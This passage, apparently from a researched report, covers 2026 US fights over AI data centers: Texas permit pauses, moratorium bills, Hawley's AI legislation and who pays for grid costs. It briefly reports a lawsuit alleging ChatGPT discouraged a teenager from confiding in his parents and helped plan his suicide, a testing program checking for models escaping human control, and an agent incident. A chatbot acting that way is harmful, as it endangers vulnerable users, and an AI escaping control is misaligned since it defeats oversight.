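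Unlike a typical local moratorium, the order applied to projects already under construction. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that the order would disrupt existing contracts. Land purchases and supply deals often depend on fixed dates, and a developer that misses one may owe money. Troutman Pepper Locke, another law firm, advised clients to check whether their contracts excused delays caused by a change in the law or by events outside their control.

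On September 21, Abbott extended the halt to permits from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which regulates air pollution and construction runoff. The commission would issue no permits to data centers until ERCOT and the state's water planning board had finished their reviews (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

The agency did not immediately stop approving permits. A month later, the advocacy group Public Citizen identified at least six runoff permits that it said the agency had approved for data centers after Abbott's letter. The agency replied the next day that it had suspended them (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). It also told Abbott that it had paused permits for work "directly supporting data centers," a narrower category than the permits "related to data center projects" that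 he had told it to stop.

Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had called in July for a moratorium that would last until the legislature passed new protections. She called Abbott's pause a "scam" and predicted that he would lift it on November 4, the day after the election. Hinojosa won, and on November 13 Abbott's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information. Mesa (2026) reported in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that the agency was issuing permits again by November 16, weeks before ERCOT was due to file its audit report on December 10. Abbott had issued a separate order making grid connections depend on the audit, so those may take longer to resume.

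Hinojosa has promised an "immediate moratorium" on all new data center permits, to last until the legislature acts. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists the laws she wants. Companies would have to hire licensed union labor, stop using nondisclosure agreements and prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. The state would end its subsidies, and contracts to supply data centers with water would be unenforceable if they threatened the local supply. Texans would get a say in whether and how data centers come to their communities.

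These conditions could make Hinojosa's moratorium much longer than Abbott's. The legislature meets in January, but its regular sessions last only 140 days and take place every other year. If it rejects her proposals in 2027, she would have to call a special session, give up the moratorium or keep it in place until 2029. Developers would probably sue over a pause that long, and legislators who oppose it would have a reason to pass a weaker law.

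### Proposals in Congress

Only Congress could stop developers from moving between states. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a bill to halt AI data center construction across the country until national safeguards are in place. Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also called for a national halt. A few Republicans, including Hawley, Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina and the Texas agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, have called for halts too.

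Like Hinojosa's plan, the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would end the pause only after new laws pass. Congress can take years to agree on them, so the pause could last a long time without anyone voting to extend it. Supporters may see this as an advantage, since the industry could restart construction only by accepting rules.

The bill has little chance while Donald Trump is president. In August he said that if he were a mayor or governor who could attract a large data center, "I would absolutely want it." The White House has directed federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers and their power supplies. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign adversaries are amplifying opposition to data centers, Stark reported. Democrats take control of Congress in January and could bring a moratorium to a vote, but they would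 need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

### The case for a halt

Supporters mainly argue that officials are approving projects faster than they can write rules for them. In July the chair of the Texas utility commission asked the legislature for more authority over the industry. By August ERCOT was considering requests for over 474 gigawatts of power, about 90 percent of it for data centers. Many of these requests are speculative, but regulators still have to work out which projects are real, and a project that gets its permits before new rules are written may escape them.

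A pause also lets a state examine many projects together. One data center may use an acceptable amount of water even if ten on the same river would use too much, and an ordinary permit review can miss this because it considers one applicant at a time. Kelles, a member of the State Assembly, made this argument for New York's order in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, writing that officials and the public should know the cumulative effects before the state issues more permits.

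Mistakes can be expensive to correct once a data center is running. Business Law Today reports that Amazon paid $20.5 million to settle a class action in Oregon alleging nitrate contamination of a county's only source of drinking water, though the settlement doesn't prove the claim.

A halt can also give the public more bargaining power. The city of Festus signed its contract before CRG had submitted detailed plans, and afterwards it had less to bargain with. Texas threatened to refuse grid connections, and ERCOT finished collecting the information it wanted in a little over three months. But Texas got only information, and Abbott allowed permits to resume before the legislature had changed any law. The state has yet to show that a pause can win lower bills or better protection for water.

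### The case against a halt

Opponents of the pauses point first to jobs and taxes. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union said New York's pause "kills good-paying union jobs" (WAMC, 2026). Building trades unions have become some of the industry's best advocates. Levy (2026) reports in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* that their members often answer complaints at crowded council meetings, which company executives rarely do. National union leaders told him that their ranks were growing faster than they had ever seen.

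That growth is good evidence that data centers create construction work, though much of it ends when the building is finished. The promised tax revenue is harder to judge. CRG has spoken of billions of dollars in investment, thousands of construction jobs and a long-term increase in revenue for Festus, and the city's budget shows that officials believe at least some of this. But the surplus is still a projection, and in many states tax breaks reduce what the public receives.

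A statewide halt also overrides communities that want a data center. Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, argued that local governments should be free to make their own deals with companies that offer enough in return. This argument has some force in a poor county with few other sources of revenue, but it is weaker when the burdens fall on people outside the county, who have no vote on the deal.

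Opponents of a halt also say that construction will move elsewhere. After Hinojosa's victory, the Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, said its members would keep building, and Trump said he would work with states that wanted the projects, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). Tract had already shown how easily a project can move when it took its plans to another site in the Buckeye area of Arizona.

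If a project moves only a short distance, residents near the first site escape the noise and trucks, but their electricity bills may still rise when both sites share a power market. New York and most of Texas have their own grid operators, so a halt in either state should do more to limit its residents' bills than a halt in Ohio, which shares a grid operator with other states.

Companies would find Texas harder to replace than a single site in Arizona. CNN reported after the election that about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction was due to take place in Texas. Few other states could quickly supply that much land and power. If Georgia and other large states paused construction at the same time as Texas, companies would have to wait, pay more or build abroad.

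A national halt would leave them only the first and last of those choices for new sites. Trump regards data centers as critical to winning the AI race with China, and he and other opponents of a halt fear it would send computing power and jobs to other countries. No national moratorium has taken effect, so this is untested. A pause with no end date would give companies a strong reason to look abroad, though they would still have to find power, chips and willing neighbors there.

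## Josh Hawley and the division among Republicans

Hawley joined the calls for a national halt only after the midterms. For more than a year before that, he had sponsored bills that would let AI companies keep building data centers and selling chatbots, but under rules many of them opposed. In January 2026, Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* described his bet that children's safety, jobs and rising electricity bills could turn Republicans against the big technology companies.

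Hawley, who has young children, told Axios that he had become more convinced that regulation was needed after talking to parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots. He thought voters could easily understand the danger of higher electricity costs, since many already found their bills too high and a data center could raise them further. "That's not speculative," he said. He also objected to chatbots that challenged people's religious beliefs.

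Hawley's position put him at odds with the White House, which wanted AI to develop quickly and with few rules. He had also opposed attempts by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, to temporarily stop states from regulating AI. In February he warned that if his party ignored voters' demand for protection from higher energy costs, voters would make sure it got the message. "It'll probably be unpleasant," he told Davidson and Portuondo (2026) for *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress*.

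In June, a few weeks after telling the Journal that people felt under siege, Hawley opened an essay in The Free Press with an example from his own state, the meeting in Festus and the election that followed. He presented the election as the voters' response to a council that had relied on a developer's promises, but did not mention that the project had survived it.

In the essay, Hawley called AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill" and did not propose a moratorium. He wanted the government to find out how AI was affecting the job market and to help workers adapt. He rejected a universal basic income because he thought people needed work for its dignity as well as its pay. He also wanted binding rules requiring data center owners to supply their own power and protect local water. On safety, he told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT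 for months. Adam's parents allege that the chatbot discouraged him from telling them he was struggling and helped him plan his death. OpenAI has denied responsibility in court.

### Hawley's AI bills

The press release that came with the essay listed six bills, and all but one dated from 2025.

| Bill | Introduced | Hawley's main partner | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | July 2025 | Richard Blumenthal | Let people sue companies that use their data or creative work without consent |
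| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Richard Blumenthal | Make developers of the largest models submit them to federal testing |
| AI LEAD Act | September 2025 | Richard Durbin, the lead sponsor | Let people sue over harm from defective AI systems |
| GUARD Act | October 2025 | Richard Blumenthal | Ban AI companions for minors |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | November 2025 | Mark Warner | Make large employers report layoffs caused by AI |
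| GRID Act | February 2026 | Richard Blumenthal | Make data centers supply their own power |

All of these partners are Democrats. Blumenthal, of Connecticut, has worked with Hawley on technology for years.

### Taking data centers off the grid

The *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is the only one of the six that deals with data centers. It would require new private data centers of 20 megawatts or more to get all their electricity, including backup power, from sources entirely separate from the grid. The rule would take effect 180 days after the bill became law. A data center counts as new until it starts operating, so a company with a half-finished building and a signed utility contract would apparently have six months to open it or find another source of power.

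Data centers that were already running could stay on the grid for up to ten years, but each would need a Zero Rate Effect Certificate from the energy secretary every year. The secretary would study how the data center affected peak demand, local power prices and the cost of grid equipment. The secretary would issue the certificate only if the data center did not raise other customers' rates, or if the company paid credits to offset the full increase.

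A company that broke the rule would owe at least $1 million a day. That comes to $365 million a year, which would probably ruin the owner of a 20-megawatt data center but is only about 2 percent of the cost of the $16 billion project in Saline, Michigan. The bill sets no maximum penalty, so the largest companies could owe more.

The bill would also make companies publish their land purchases, utility contracts and any related subsidies. Residents of Festus would have learned of their data center much sooner under such a rule.

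Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, liked the bill's simplicity. He told Axios that it "bans all new grid-connected industrial computing facilities," which keeps utilities from passing the costs of new data centers on to the public. Craig Lawrence, a partner at an energy investment firm in Texas, expected the courts to strike it down because states regulate utilities. The drafters seem to have foreseen this objection, since the bill opens with findings that data centers affect interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate.

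Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) also quoted Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who feared lenders would pull back and many projects in development would stall. Analysts at Capstone, a policy research firm, thought that the bill would help independent power producers but that the largest cloud companies would "staunchly oppose" it.

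Data centers that left the grid would still affect their neighbors. Most companies that needed a lot of power quickly would probably burn gas, as xAI did in Southaven. The bill requires such generators to comply with pollution laws according to their actual use and emissions, but turbines that comply still pollute. The data centers would also compete with utilities for gas and turbines, which could raise electricity prices even without a shared power line. Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026) that the bill would ensure that companies did not pass their costs on to consumers. The bill would keep consumers from paying for the data centers' wires and substations, but it can't guarantee that they won't pay more for fuel.

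The bill went to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which had not held a hearing on it by late February. A spokesperson for John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said then that Thune had no imminent plans to bring data center bills to the floor. Hawley and Blumenthal doubted that their bill would get a vote, and Blumenthal expected technology companies to praise the idea publicly while working against it privately.

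Other senators had milder proposals. Tom Cotton's would loosen federal regulations for data centers that build their own power supplies, but not require them to do so. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, would let data centers stay on the grid if they paid for the extra capacity they needed. In February he was still looking for a Republican co-sponsor, though he said Republicans had told him they supported the basic idea.

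### Chatbots and minors

Hawley got much further with the GUARD Act. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and make them check users' ages. Chatbots would have to tell users of every age that they are not human and have no professional credentials. A company would commit a crime if its chatbot engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The version that Hawley introduced in October 2025 set fines of up to $100,000 per offense.

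On April 30, 2026, with parents of some of the affected children watching, the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties groups objected that the bill's language was too broad. Age checks are a particular difficulty because a company cannot identify which users are minors without also checking the adults.

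The bill reached the Senate's calendar on May 11, which made it available for a vote but did not schedule one. The legislative tracker Bill Sponsor listed no Senate vote by mid-May. In his June essay, Hawley wrote that the committee vote "should tell you where the country stands," and that the pressure against holding a floor vote showed which companies still had power.

The official text from the U.S. Senate (2026) lists 19 co-sponsors, including six Republicans. Among the six are Cotton, whose own data center bill avoids mandates, and Mike Lee of Utah, who chairs the committee where the GRID Act was waiting. Republicans who dislike regulating business seem much more willing to support rules for chatbots that talk to children than rules for data centers.

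### Jobs, testing and lawsuits

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired, retrained or decided not to replace because of AI. The figures would be useful because existing job statistics cannot separate the effects of AI from other causes. But employers would decide which layoffs to attribute to AI, and some may exaggerate the number to impress investors or understate it to avoid bad publicity.

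The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would cover the most powerful models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Their developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, training data and other material on request. The program would test for dangers such as a model escaping human control. A developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, the same minimum as in the GRID Act.

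The other two bills would leave enforcement largely to the courts. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, so anyone harmed by a chatbot could sue its developer for a defective design or a failure to warn of danger. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue. Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who leads the bill, did not run for reelection in 2026, so its supporters will need a new lead sponsor to revive it next year.

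The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted work without express consent. A winner could collect the largest of actual damages, three times the company's profit from the use, or $1,000, and possibly punitive damages. If a million people each won the minimum, the company would owe $1 billion. Axios described the bill as barring companies from training models on copyrighted works, but a developer could still do so, though it would have strong reasons to buy permission first.

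### Hawley's call for a moratorium

In September 2026, Hawley added a seventh bill, the No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act. It would stop major technology companies from getting special tax breaks when they build in low-income communities. The only penalty would be the loss of the tax break. The same month, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, announced a broader plan to impose a federal tax equal to any tax incentive that a state or local government gives a data center (Staver, 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*).

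Hawley called for a "MORATORIUM on data centers" about a week after the midterms, in an X post listing what Senate Republicans could do in the six weeks before they lost their majority. It came second on the list, between defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. A Washington Examiner article reprinted in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* reported that no Republican senator had previously backed a federal moratorium.

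Hawley's office told the newspaper that the moratorium should last until Congress passed "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases." That condition is narrower than the national safeguards that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill requires. Congress could meet it with a single law on electricity, perhaps the GRID Act itself. But rates also rise because of storms, fuel prices and old equipment, so Congress would have to specify which increases the law covers.

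Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026) examined which senators might join Hawley. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, had said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, wanted a statewide one. Blumenthal had not called for a full moratorium, and only Sanders had clearly called for a national one. Matt Hasan, an economist whom Newsweek interviewed, thought Hawley had found a real problem but considered a national halt a blunt and costly answer. He warned against confusing senators who want companies to pay their own way with senators who would stop construction everywhere. The Senate does not appear to have voted on a moratorium since Hawley's post.

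### Trump's defense of data centers

President Trump defended data centers throughout the year, even as Republican candidates moved away from them. In August he said that "the jobs are enormous and the money paid, the taxes paid, are just enormous," and told an interviewer that communities that refused data centers were making a mistake. He admitted that the industry needed "a little public relations help," according to Levy, which implies that he thought its problem was mainly a failure to persuade the public.

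Besides speaking for the industry, his administration was speeding up permits, helping companies connect data centers to power plants and high-voltage lines, and working to turn Cold War uranium enrichment plants into sites for data centers and generators. *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) noted that the administration had also taken ownership stakes in semiconductor companies in return for federal money, so the government stands to gain if demand for chips keeps growing.

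On electricity bills, however, Trump and Hawley wanted much the same result. Trump promised in January that AI data centers would not raise bills, and in his State of the Union address in February he said technology giants had agreed to pay for their own energy. Hawley presented the GRID Act as a way to make the president's promise permanent. Blumenthal argued that the country needed a law because the administration tended to lose enthusiasm, "especially when Big Tech is the adversary." In September Trump said he would sign a Republican electricity bill that the House had passed, but a Democrat blocked it in the Senate because he thought it too weak. Hawley's moratorium breaks with Trump much more sharply, since it would stop the construction the president wants.

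### Republicans who changed their minds

Hawley took up AI early, but several Republicans called for a halt to data centers before he did, including Sid Miller in Texas and Representative Nancy Mace, who had entered the race for governor of South Carolina the year before. In June, Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania instead proposed a bill to restrict developers' right to sue towns that reject a data center. Developers would also have to sign a binding agreement on community benefits or lose federal tax incentives, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026).

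The biggest shift among Republicans came in August, after polls had made the political danger clear. Elliott cited a national survey in which opinion moved 12 points against new data centers between March and July. In Michigan, Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for Senate, called for a one-year moratorium after earlier supporting construction. In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity, who was running for governor, backed a temporary moratorium, though in January she had said the state should welcome more data centers.

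The quickest reversal was in Florida, where Representative Byron Donalds was running for governor. He mocked opponents of data centers and said, "There ain't no bans coming." A few weeks later he spent more than $2 million on a single advertisement that promised to protect the state from data centers, and he won the Republican primary.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott promised to ask the legislature to end a tax break worth more than $1 billion a year, on top of the audit and pause he had ordered. Attorney General Ken Paxton then proposed blocking data centers that could use Chinese technology and holding data centers responsible for AI that endangers children. Paxton's plan let him respond to voters' anger while talking about China and child safety, on which Republicans mostly agree.

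Some Republicans could attack Democrats over data centers. Tom Tiffany, the nominee for governor of Wisconsin, called his opponent "Data Center David Crowley." In Ohio, though, a memo from Senate Republicans' campaign arm described data centers as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck," referring to Republican Senator Jon Husted, who was behind in the polls. Husted sponsored the Senate version of the electricity bill that failed in September.

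Voters had reason to distrust some of these changes. Abbott said that "Texans must come first," but the state ended his pause soon after he lost (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*). Rogers lost too. Elliott had thought that Trump's support for data centers would make it harder for any Republican to sound convincing about them. The defeats fit that view but don't prove it, because Republicans did badly in much of the country that night.

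### Conviction and ambition

Axios called Hawley a potential candidate for president in 2028, and Trump cannot run again. A Republican who wants to succeed him might benefit from championing a popular cause that Trump has rejected. Hawley has also openly told other Republicans that his position would win them votes.

But he is probably not merely following the polls, because his dispute with technology companies is much older than the backlash. As Missouri's attorney general, he opened an investigation of Google in 2017. In the Senate, he proposed a ban on endless scrolling and similar social media features in 2019, and he published the book *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in 2021. He and Blumenthal proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Five of his seven recent bills also came before 2026.

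The moratorium is harder to explain as a long-held belief. Hawley did not ask for one in the GRID Act or in his June essay, and he adopted it only after his party lost an election in which data centers were a major issue. Newsweek described the call as a reaction to those losses. The most likely explanation is that Hawley sincerely distrusts technology companies and that the election persuaded him to ask for more. Ambition would have led him to most of the same bills as conviction.

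### What has become law

None of Hawley's seven bills appears to have become law. They will all expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and he or his partners will have to reintroduce them. Other politicians have moved toward his position on electricity costs, but it is hard to say how much of that shift he caused, because the House passed a different bill and Trump had made his own promise before the GRID Act existed.

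Hawley has changed technology law before. *josh hawley*, a collection of posts by Masnick, Szoka and Bode on the blog Techdirt, describes his ban on TikTok on government devices, which is still in force. The ban's effect depends on the people who apply it. In July 2026, government lawyers decided that the administration could use TikTok again because the app had new owners, although its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, kept 19.9 percent. If Congress passed the GRID Act, the energy secretary would similarly have to decide whether a data center had raised its neighbors' rates, and a secretary who wanted more data centers could issue certificates generously.

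When Republicans lose the majority, Hawley will lose the power to call hearings as a subcommittee chair. He used it to question experts about who is liable when AI agents act on their own, and he opened an investigation of OpenAI after a July incident involving its agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. But his bills may do better under the Democrats, because his main partners are Democrats and their party will decide what reaches the floor. The GUARD Act has the best prospects because senators of both parties already support it. The GRID Act and a moratorium would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

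## Who pays for electricity, the grid and tax breaks

Hawley's GRID Act would take new data centers off the grid. Most other proposals would keep them connected but make their owners pay more. The right amount is hard to determine because a data center can either raise or lower its neighbors' electricity bills.

### How the cost reaches a household

Utilities are spending billions of dollars on new grid equipment for data centers and recovering the money from everyone in the region, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, from Senator Warren's office. Regulators could make the data centers pay the full cost instead. But a high-voltage line built for a data center may also carry power to homes, which gives the line's owner a reason to ask other customers to share the cost.

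Suppose a utility spends $500 million a year on its plants and lines and sells 5 million megawatt-hours of electricity. All customers pay the same rate, so a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year pays $1,000, not counting fuel. A developer then plans a data center that would buy another million megawatt-hours a year, or about 114 megawatts around the clock.

| What happens | Utility's yearly cost | Megawatt-hours sold | Household pays |
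|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $500 million | 5 million | $1,000 |
| The data center opens and needs $60 million a year in new equipment | $560 million | 6 million | $933 |
| The data center opens and needs $160 million a year in new equipment | $660 million | 6 million | $1,100 |
| The utility adds $60 million a year in equipment, but the data center never opens | $560 million | 5 million | $1,120 |

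The household saves money if the new equipment costs less than $100 million a year, because the data center then pays more toward the system than it adds in costs. This is most likely where the utility has spare plants and lines. If the utility has to build a new power plant, the cost can easily exceed that amount. Regulators can still protect the household by putting the data center on a separate rate that covers the full $160 million.

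A separate rate does not help if the data center never opens, because nobody would pay it. The utility also needs a contract that makes the company pay whether or not it uses the power, and a deposit or guarantee in case the company goes bankrupt.

Georgia has taken a large risk on future data center demand. In late 2025, its Public Service Commission allowed Georgia Power to add nearly 10 gigawatts of capacity, mostly for current and projected data center demand, according to The Blackshear Times' *Legislation to insulate consumers from data center electricity costs passes House committee* (2026). The bill would make data centers alone pay the costs, but there may be too few of them to do so if the projected demand does not arrive.

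### Capacity costs on the PJM grid

Data centers can raise bills even if they pay for every wire and substation they need. The clearest evidence comes from PJM, which operates a grid serving all or part of 13 states, including Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia. PJM buys capacity at auction and generally pays every generator it selects in an area the same price, set by the most expensive one it needs. A small rise in demand can therefore increase what PJM pays for all its capacity. If PJM needs 5 percent more capacity and the price doubles, the total cost rises by 110 percent.

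PJM's independent market monitor, which checks whether the auctions are competitive, estimated that demand from data centers added $9.3 billion to capacity costs in one year, an increase of 174 percent. Hürriyet Daily News' *Data center backlash scrambles US midterm politics* reported the estimate in August. By that estimate, capacity would have cost about $5.3 billion without the data centers, rather than about $14.7 billion. PJM serves some 67 million people, so the increase is roughly $140 per person, although businesses, including the data centers themselves, pay part of it.

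The monitor had to estimate what PJM would have paid without data centers. PJM also buys capacity in advance, so some of the demand comes from expected data centers that are not yet running. If developers never build them, customers will have paid for capacity they did not need. The estimate can't be applied to the whole country. Texas has no capacity auction, and Georgia Power owns many of its plants and recovers their cost through rates that the state approves.

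In January 2026 the White House intervened in the PJM market, saying this would lead to record power plant construction and make technology companies pay for the plants whether or not they used them. New supply should eventually lower capacity prices, but large plants take years to build.

### Evidence that data centers do not always raise rates

In *Data Centers Taxpayers Can Be Victors Not Victims in the AI Revolution*, the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, cites an analysis of electricity prices in 2025. The analysis found that electricity cost an average of 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in the ten states with the most data centers and 14.39 cents in the other states. It also found a slight tendency for prices to have risen faster over the past decade in the states with the most data centers.

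These averages show that a state can have many data centers without unusually expensive power, but not what its prices would have been without the data centers. Companies may prefer states where power is already cheap, and PJM's capacity costs reach customers in states with few data centers. If the averages cover every type of customer, they could also hide a rise in household bills, because large users usually pay less per kilowatt-hour and pull the average down.

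Amazon paid the consulting firm E3 to study Amazon's data centers. The real estate news site Bisnow reported that E3 found they did not contribute meaningfully to rising power costs. Amazon published the study hours after three Democratic senators announced an inquiry into the subject. The timing and the sponsor are reasons for caution, but the result is plausible for a company that pays the full cost of serving its sites in places with enough power. It would be much less plausible as a claim about all data centers on the PJM grid, which is short of capacity.

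For most households, it is hard to separate the effect of data centers on the electricity bill from everything else. Neuman (2026), in *AI data centers*, reported that it was difficult to determine how much residential customers benefit and how much they pay for the benefit. At the request of Warren and Hawley, the federal Energy Information Administration announced plans for its first mandatory survey of data centers' energy use. The survey would show how much power each data center uses, but not necessarily who paid for the equipment that delivers it.

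### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

President Trump's main response to complaints about electricity bills was a pledge by technology companies. On March 4, 2026, he gathered seven technology leaders at the White House to sign it, according to RTO Insider's *Trump Gets Tech Execs to Sign ‘Ratepayer Protection Pledge’* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

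The official text, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), contains five commitments:

- to build, bring or buy enough new power supply for their data centers and pay its full cost
- to pay for all the upgrades to power lines and other delivery equipment that their data centers require
- to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power
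- to hire and train local people
- to help keep the grid reliable, and to share their backup generators during shortages "whenever possible"

The first commitment could limit capacity costs if the new supply arrives as soon as the new demand, and the third deals with the risk that a data center never opens. But the text sets no deadline or penalty and appoints no one to check whether companies comply. A customer whose bill rises has no evident way to enforce the commitments.

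In July Trump expanded the pledge to 55 utilities, 106 electricity cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 Republican governors. NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* described it as non-binding. The governors signed a separate paragraph promising to carry out the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions." Greg Abbott of Texas, one of the signers, ordered his audit of data centers within weeks.

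The White House now counts more than 300 participating organizations, which it says cover about 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. Its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page acknowledges that skeptics doubted anyone could enforce the pledge, because regulators, buyers and sellers determine power prices. The White House replies that all of these parties have now made commitments. But fewer than half of the governors have signed, and a state's utility commission, not its governor, normally approves rates. The additional signatures also don't create a penalty for breaking the pledge.

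Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge* concluded that the pledge "has no real teeth" and reported that the energy industry was largely indifferent to it. Still, the pledge had complicated plans for at least one major transmission line whose cost would have been added to customers' rates. Regulators and opponents can cite a public promise against a company even if they can't enforce it in court.

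The pledge becomes enforceable when its terms become part of a utility contract or state rules. Ohio already has special rates for large users, and Pennsylvania requires developers to cover infrastructure costs. In May the Oklahoma legislature sent its governor a bill to protect families and small businesses from the costs of serving data centers and other very large users, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *OK Legislature Advances Data Center Ratepayer Protection Bill to Governor* (2026).

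### The House bill and Heinrich's alternative

Members of Congress tried to put some of the pledge into law. The Ratepayer Protection Act came from Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, and Husted sponsored it in the Senate. Davidson (2026), in *House committee approves data center energy bill*, called it the first major bipartisan push in Congress to address the energy effects of data centers. The House committee approved it 52 to 0 in July, and the full House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16.

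The bill sets out a standard for data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts. Under the standard, a utility would have to charge each data center the full added cost of any power plant, transmission line or local equipment needed to serve it, and the data center would have to provide financial guarantees. The bill would require state regulators to consider the standard, but they could reject it.

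The Ratepayer Protection Act would ensure only that states consider special electricity rates for data centers, which some states, including Ohio, already charge. Its sponsors promised more. Representative Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the act "will ensure that data centers pay their own way," according to the committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026).

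The weak requirement may help explain why the industry could accept the bill. *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) reported that Google and Microsoft backed it. The Data Center Coalition endorsed an earlier version that covered any large electricity user except housing. Manufacturers objected to that version, and the committee narrowed the bill to data centers. The coalition then complained that the change left the public exposed to the costs of other large users, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands*. The coalition had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it had a point, because a new factory can also require an expensive substation.

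On September 17 Husted asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected, saying the bill did not go far enough. He asked for unanimous consent to pass his own bill, the GRID Savings Act, and Bernie Moreno of Ohio objected. "The term do-nothing Congress exists for a reason," Moreno said, according to The News International's *Bill aimed at protecting Americans from data centre energy costs blocked* (2026).

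Unlike Hawley's similarly named GRID Act, Heinrich's bill would keep data centers on the grid. It would direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power lines, to write rules for users of 150 megawatts or more. These users would go through a review like the one new power plants already face, make financial commitments and pay for certain grid upgrades. They could also finance larger transmission lines in exchange for the right to use them. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act* factsheet calls the developers' commitments at the White House "just a promise."

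| | Trump's pledge | Ratepayer Protection Act | GRID Savings Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Data centers of companies that sign | Data centers of 100 megawatts or more at one site | Any user of 150 megawatts or more, except homes |
| Costs they would pay | New power supply and delivery equipment | New power plants, transmission lines and local equipment | Certain grid upgrades |
| Legal force | None | States must consider the standard but may reject it | FERC must write binding rules |
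| Status in early December 2026 | In effect as a voluntary promise | Passed by the House only | Passed by neither chamber |

Heinrich's bill is stricter than the House bill but does not cover everything in it. Its factsheet covers grid connections, not the cost of new power plants. A summary by the legislative tracker PRIA, *GRID Savings Act of 2026*, indicates that the bill would also leave out the main Texas grid. The bill would measure the 150 megawatts at a single connection point, so a company might try to divide a large campus among several connections.

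Neither bill would do much about the capacity costs that PJM's monitor estimated. A data center could pay for all the equipment it needs and still push up the price at the next auction. To prevent that, its owner would have to add supply to the grid at the same time as the new demand, as envisaged in the pledge, or cut the data center's power use when electricity is scarce.

The Senate does not appear to have passed either bill since September, and both will expire in early January. Heinrich had promised to make his bill a top priority if Democrats won the Senate and he became chair of the energy committee, according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* (2026). He can now expect that chance. Trump has said only that he would sign the House version, so Heinrich may have to choose between a weak law and a veto. A compromise could keep the House bill's list of costs and require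 states to adopt the standard rather than just consider it, but companies that supported the weaker requirement might then oppose the bill.

### What seven companies told Senate investigators

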